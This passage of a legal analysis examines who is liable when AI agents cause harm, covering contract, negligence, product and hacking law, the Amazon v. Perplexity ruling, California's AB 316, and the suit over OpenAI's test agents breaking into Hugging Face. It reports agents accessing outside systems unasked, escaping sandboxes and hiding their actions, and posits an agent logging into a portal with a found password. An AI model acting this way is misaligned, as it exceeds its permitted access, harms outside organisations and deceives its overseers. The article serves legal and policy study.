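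The Medicare case suggests reporting in two stages. A developer could send the affected organisation a short warning within a day or two, saying which system its agent reached and how, then send a full account after checking the facts. The warning needs to go to an office that checks messages at night and at weekends. Developers should also report near misses to a public body, without announcing each one publicly, because the signs OpenAI's staff saw in June could have alerted other laboratories that ran similar tests.

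METR wants companies to go further by systematically logging all incidents in which agents act against their users' intentions. It has already documented 44 such incidents involving agents from major developers, including escapes from sandboxes and attempts to hide what they had done. Under its proposal, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents. They would try to establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned repairs would remove the cause.

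The researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, they could remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. That is far more access than the outside researchers had at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face.

Such access would expose trade secrets and details of unrepaired flaws, so investigators could not publish everything. METR accepts that a full investigation might take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish the basic facts. A victim could use those facts to claim compensation while investigators kept looking for the cause in training. Publication also helps others avoid the same failure. Australia released its review's recommendations but not its findings, so other agencies with old portals cannot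 learn from the details of what went wrong.

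## How the law assigns responsibility today

Few laws deal specifically with AI agents, so courts mostly apply older rules on contracts, carelessness, defective products and hacking. Each rule requires the person or company suing to prove different things. A supplier with an unpaid invoice has an easy case because its customer owed the money anyway. It is much harder for a victim to win if an agent broke into a computer system without anyone ordering it to, because hacking laws depend on what somebody intended.

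### Contracts made by software

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person and can commit that person to a contract. An AI agent doesn't meet this definition. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so if the invoice agent orders paper, the order is the firm's. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The seller must prove that the order came from the firm's software and that the terms were clear, but not that anyone at the firm had read them.

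Treating software as only an instrument becomes awkward when an agent does something its user would never have done. A firm can sometimes escape a contract that an employee had no authority to make. But if the firm's software is only an instrument and orders 4,000 boxes of paper instead of 40, the order looks like the firm's own mistake, which the firm can usually undo only if the seller knew or should have known about it.

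When both sides of a contract use software to make it, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led to trades at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer of the trading software had known, found he had not known of any mistake, and upheld the trades. Nobody decides in advance which prices a language model will accept, so courts may be unable to apply this test to an AI agent.

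In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, though it is often cited as a contract case. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it had carelessly given him false information, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Its decision does not bind other courts.

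*Mobley v. Workday* might help claimants bring claims against the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him when he applied for jobs. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday itself, rather than its software, was the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The judge did not decide whether the tools discriminated. The ruling also relied on discrimination laws that expressly cover employers' agents, so it may not extend to a vendor of invoice software.

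### Negligence and financial loss

Fault-based liability usually means negligence, so the claimant has to prove carelessness, and courts have not settled what counts as carelessness in cases involving agents. But some risks are now much harder to call unforeseeable, because Google has joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in disclosing that its models broke into outside systems, according to *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

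The type of harm is often a bigger obstacle. In many common-law countries, negligence does not normally cover purely financial loss unless the two sides had a special relationship, such as the one between Moffatt and the airline whose advice he relied on. The paper supplier's €45 in overdraft charges is a purely financial loss. Courts limit such claims because one mistake can cost a great many people money. This limit matters a great deal for AI agents because many of them handle money and information but cannot physically injure anyone.

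### Defective products

In much of the United States, manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products. The claimant must prove that the product was defective when it left the manufacturer and that the defect caused the harm. For a defective design, many states also require proof that a safer alternative was feasible.

It is unclear how far product liability applies to software. It is even harder to say when an agent is defective, because an agent that makes one wrong payment in 2,000 may be more accurate than the person it replaced. Product liability also generally excludes purely financial loss.

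Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, software, including AI systems, counts as a product. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but need not show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider any ability it has to keep learning. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control.

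Under the directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers may still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. For AI agents, this defence could lead to long arguments about which tests were possible.

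Only natural persons can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not property used exclusively for professional purposes or data used professionally. The paper supplier gets nothing because it is a company and its loss is financial. PocketOS, the car rental software company that lost its live database, would also get nothing for that loss. If a household agent deleted someone's family photographs, the owner might have a claim.

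### Hacking laws and intent

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its most commonly used provision applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or beyond their authorisation, and obtains information. A company that sues under it must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

If someone tells an agent to break into a server, that person intends the access, and the agent is a hacking tool. The law is harder to apply when nobody requested the break-in. OpenAI's staff meant to run a test, and its agents targeted Hugging Face, but the law requires that a person intended the unauthorised access. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the companies.

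Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thinks prosecutors could use existing laws against a company that tests agents recklessly. However, the CFAA's main provision on reckless damage also requires intentional unauthorised access. The argument for intent is stronger if staff discover an agent inside somebody else's system and leave it running.

The FBI has not publicly announced an investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create such models intending to commit a crime. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. Both statements leave open what would happen to a company that meant no harm but ignored warnings.

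Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares such a company to the owner of a tiger who leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison explains why the company should pay for the harm, but not why it would be guilty of hacking. In many places, someone who keeps a tiger must pay for any injury it causes, even if the cage was locked, but hacking laws contain no such rule for software.

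### Amazon v. Perplexity

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal appeals court had to decide who accesses a website when a customer sends an AI agent there. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity chose not to send a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

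The district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out. Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform* explains that the judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision that a website can bar an outside company even if users have given that company their passwords.

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, lifted the order on 4 August. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Comet's assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, so the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers.

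The assistant could not be the intruder because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means people and companies. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges, and it applied the rule that courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The claim under California's hacking law was unlikely to succeed for the same reasons.

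The EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, considers this legally and technically correct. But the ruling may move the dispute to users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue users instead. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, as a footnote in the opinion confirms. Goldman sees a conflict because a website needs some way to keep out hostile software, but people shouldn't face legal trouble for failing to check every site's terms.

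The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, such as under tort law, which includes negligence. On 10 September it let the ruling stand despite Amazon's request for another hearing (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. At a hearing in November, the district judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had narrowed the case but let claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

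The law on unsupervised agents therefore remains unsettled. Perplexity's customers told the assistant to shop, and their own browsers contacted Amazon. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was running the agents in its own test, and no customer had asked for the attack. If an agent is a tool, OpenAI looks like its user, so reasoning that helped Perplexity could hurt OpenAI, though a claimant would still have to prove intent.

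### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred the argument that Air Canada tried. Under section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, known as AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

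AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a new right to compensation. The claimant in a negligence case still has to prove carelessness. The law therefore changes less than it seems to, although it should stop a defendant from treating the agent as a separate wrongdoer.

A lawsuit against OpenAI could test the limits of AB 316. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued in San Francisco on 29 September over the attack on Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST alleges OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission, or caused someone or something else to do so. LASST cites AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from blaming its agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

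OpenAI could accept that the agents' autonomy is no defence and still deny that it knew about the access. LASST must prove that OpenAI knew, so denying it is not strictly a defence. But the arguments about autonomy and knowledge rest on almost the same facts, and a court would have to decide whether AB 316 affects both. The Ninth Circuit's reading of California's hacking law does not bind the state's own courts, which could interpret "causing" access more broadly.

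LASST must also show that it is entitled to sue over an attack on someone else. Hugging Face is not involved in the case, and California's hacking law gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data. LASST therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, arguing that it had to spend staff time and money responding to the incident, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

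LASST wants a court order that bars OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and requires safer development practices, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. The Unfair Competition Law allows such orders and the return of money, but not damages, so even a complete victory would not compensate Hugging Face.

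### Florida's consumer-protection suit

The Florida Attorney General is suing OpenAI under the state's law against unfair and deceptive business practices and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Such a claim depends on how a company treated or misled consumers, so the state does not have to prove intent to hack anyone.

On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The state argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). A judge who granted the request would have to decide what counts as an adequate guardrail, a technical question that a specialist regulator could probably answer better. No ruling had been reported by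 early December.

Eight other state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that their cases concern ChatGPT's risks to children and other vulnerable users. The cases may therefore settle little about agents.

### Duties before anything goes wrong

The EU AI Act sets duties for providers, which develop AI systems or models and put them on the market, and for deployers, which use the systems in their work. The Act has no separate category for agents. The duties depend mainly on what a system is for, and the strictest apply to listed high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

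| Party | Main duties for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Provider | Manage risks, build in automatic logs and human oversight, supply instructions, and make the system accurate and secure |
| Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people with enough authority, keep logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents |

The EU has postponed these duties, so they do not yet apply. Even when they do, the invoice firm will have few duties under the act, because paying suppliers isn't on the high-risk list. If the agent writes to suppliers, its provider must design it so that the suppliers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

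Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. But the act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. This exemption could cover part of a test like OpenAI's in July, although it does not apply to tests in real-world conditions, and one of the two models was already on sale.

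Regulators can fine companies that break the act, but it gives victims no right to compensation. Victims have to claim under the Product Liability Directive or national law.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026 by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, deals with agents directly. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's access to tools and data before deployment, make particular people accountable, and decide which actions need human approval. It also recommends testing and monitoring agents and training their users. The invoice firm's supplier list and payment caps fit this advice. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do. A claimant could also cite the framework as evidence of what a careful firm would have done.

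### Proposed US laws

In early October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would address the problem of intent. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the bill would apply different tests to operators and developers.

- **Operators** would be liable under the CFAA if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
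- **Developers** would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards.

Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences. For a developer, the main question would then be how well it had guarded against a known danger, which is much easier to investigate than whether anyone wanted the break-in. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in July, so it could hardly deny knowing that they might be able to hack.

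In MeriTalk's summary of the bill, "recklessness" refers to the agent's conduct. If the bill uses the word the same way, a court will have to decide what recklessness means for software that the Ninth Circuit has called a tool. A test based on the operator's recklessness would be clearer.

Donald Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, arguing that it could hold back American technology. Patel objects more narrowly that it would be wrong to punish people who lawfully create something that a criminal later alters. This is a serious concern for developers of models that anyone can download and modify. Requiring reasonable safeguards addresses it only if courts accept that no safeguard survives every modification. A developer might also avoid testing for hacking ability so that it could claim ignorance, although the words "reason to know" should limit this.

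The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal product-liability law for AI. A claimant could win by proving a careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. In the last case, the developer would have to pay even if it had taken all possible care. The bill would fill two of the gaps in existing law by counting unexpected skills and behaviours as part of a product's design and by covering financial harm.

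Under the bill, deployers would be liable as developers only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, or if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A firm that gave an unmodified agent unlimited access to its bank account would not normally be liable under the bill, so only other laws would give the firm a reason to limit that access.

The bill also fits internal tests poorly. Its defect rules concern the product's condition when the developer sold or distributed it, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never released. The bill gives the right to sue to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, so a company might not be able to bring a claim itself, even though the bill's headings mention harm to businesses.

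Neither proposal is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that it has not passed by then will lapse.

### What the contracts say about responsibility

Contracts already settle many of these questions between companies. AI providers' terms for business customers commonly make the customer "solely responsible" for its use of the model's output. They often also cap the provider's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the invoice firm pays €100 a month for its agent, it can recover at most €1,200 under such a cap, even if an error in the model costs it €50,000.

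Providers can reasonably defend some of these terms, because they cannot see a customer's supplier list or decide who approves its payments, and unlimited liability for a €100 subscription would make the service much more expensive. But the same terms can make the customer pay for a flaw that only the provider could have found.

Terms like these do not bind the paper supplier, which never agreed to them. The EU directive bars manufacturers from using a contract to exclude their liability to injured people. The AI LEAD Act would prevent developers from enforcing terms that unreasonably limit their liability to deployers.

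Websites also use contracts against agents. In September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated its conditions of use. According to the notice, Amazon's customers had agreed to those conditions (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Contracts are attractive after the Perplexity ruling because a company can sue for breach without proving that anybody intended to hack it.

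### Who would pay for the wrong payment

Suppose the invoice firm and its suppliers are in the same EU country. The agent has paid the packaging supplier €1,840 that the firm owed the paper supplier. The packaging supplier is now bankrupt, and the paper supplier has waited 60 days for its money.

The firm still owes the €1,840. Under the EU's rules on late payment between businesses, it also owes at least €40 in compensation and interest at eight percentage points or more above the European Central Bank's reference rate. If that rate is 2 per cent, the interest is

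€1,840 × 0.10 × 60/365 ≈ €30

The paper supplier therefore receives about €70 on top of the invoice, which more than covers its overdraft charges. A firm does not owe these extra sums if it was not responsible for the delay, but a mistake by its own software is unlikely to excuse the firm.

The firm can demand its mistaken payment back from the packaging supplier, but it has to share what is left with the other creditors. If creditors receive 10 per cent of what they are owed, the firm gets €184 and its total loss is about €1,726. The bank probably owes nothing, because it received a valid order and paid the account named in it. Checking that the payee's name matched the account would not have caught the error, because the packaging supplier owned the account.

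The firm could try to recover the rest from the agent's vendor, but it would have to prove that the vendor broke a promise in the contract. Even then, a €1,200 cap on the vendor's liability would leave the firm with a loss of about €526. A small firm would probably absorb the whole €1,726, because a lawsuit would cost more.

### Who would pay for an unauthorised login

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to find a missing invoice from a software supplier in California. The agent finds an employee's password in a forwarded email, logs in to the supplier's customer portal as that employee, and downloads other customers' invoices. The supplier spends $12,000 on an investigation.

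The loss is large enough for a claim under the CFAA, and the agent had no permission to use the password. If the agent runs on the firm's own computer, the Perplexity ruling suggests that the firm accessed the portal through the agent. But the bookkeeper only asked for an invoice, so the supplier would probably fail to prove intent. That would change if she had told the agent to use the password, or had seen what it was doing and let it continue.

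California's hacking law raises a similar problem, because the supplier would have to prove that the firm knew about the access. AB 316 would stop the firm from blaming the agent's autonomy, but the supplier would probably still have to prove that knowledge. In a negligence claim, the supplier could argue that the firm was careless to give a web-browsing agent a mailbox full of passwords without limiting the sites it could enter. That argument is strong, but the investigation costs may be purely financial loss, which California courts often exclude.

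The supplier's best chance is a contract claim against the firm. If the firm agreed to portal terms that forbid using another person's password, it probably broke them, even if it did not mean to. It would then probably have to pay at least part of the $12,000, and its agreement with the agent's provider would limit how much it could recover from the provider. The supplier never accepted that limit, so it could also sue the provider directly. However, it would have to prove that the provider was careless and overcome the same restriction on claims for financial loss.

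After the July attack, Hugging Face had no separate deployer to sue. It would have trouble proving intent in a hacking claim, and a negligence claim might run into the limit on recovering financial loss. But OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer. If their agreement covered the agents' conduct, a claim for breach of contract might be easier to win than one for hacking.
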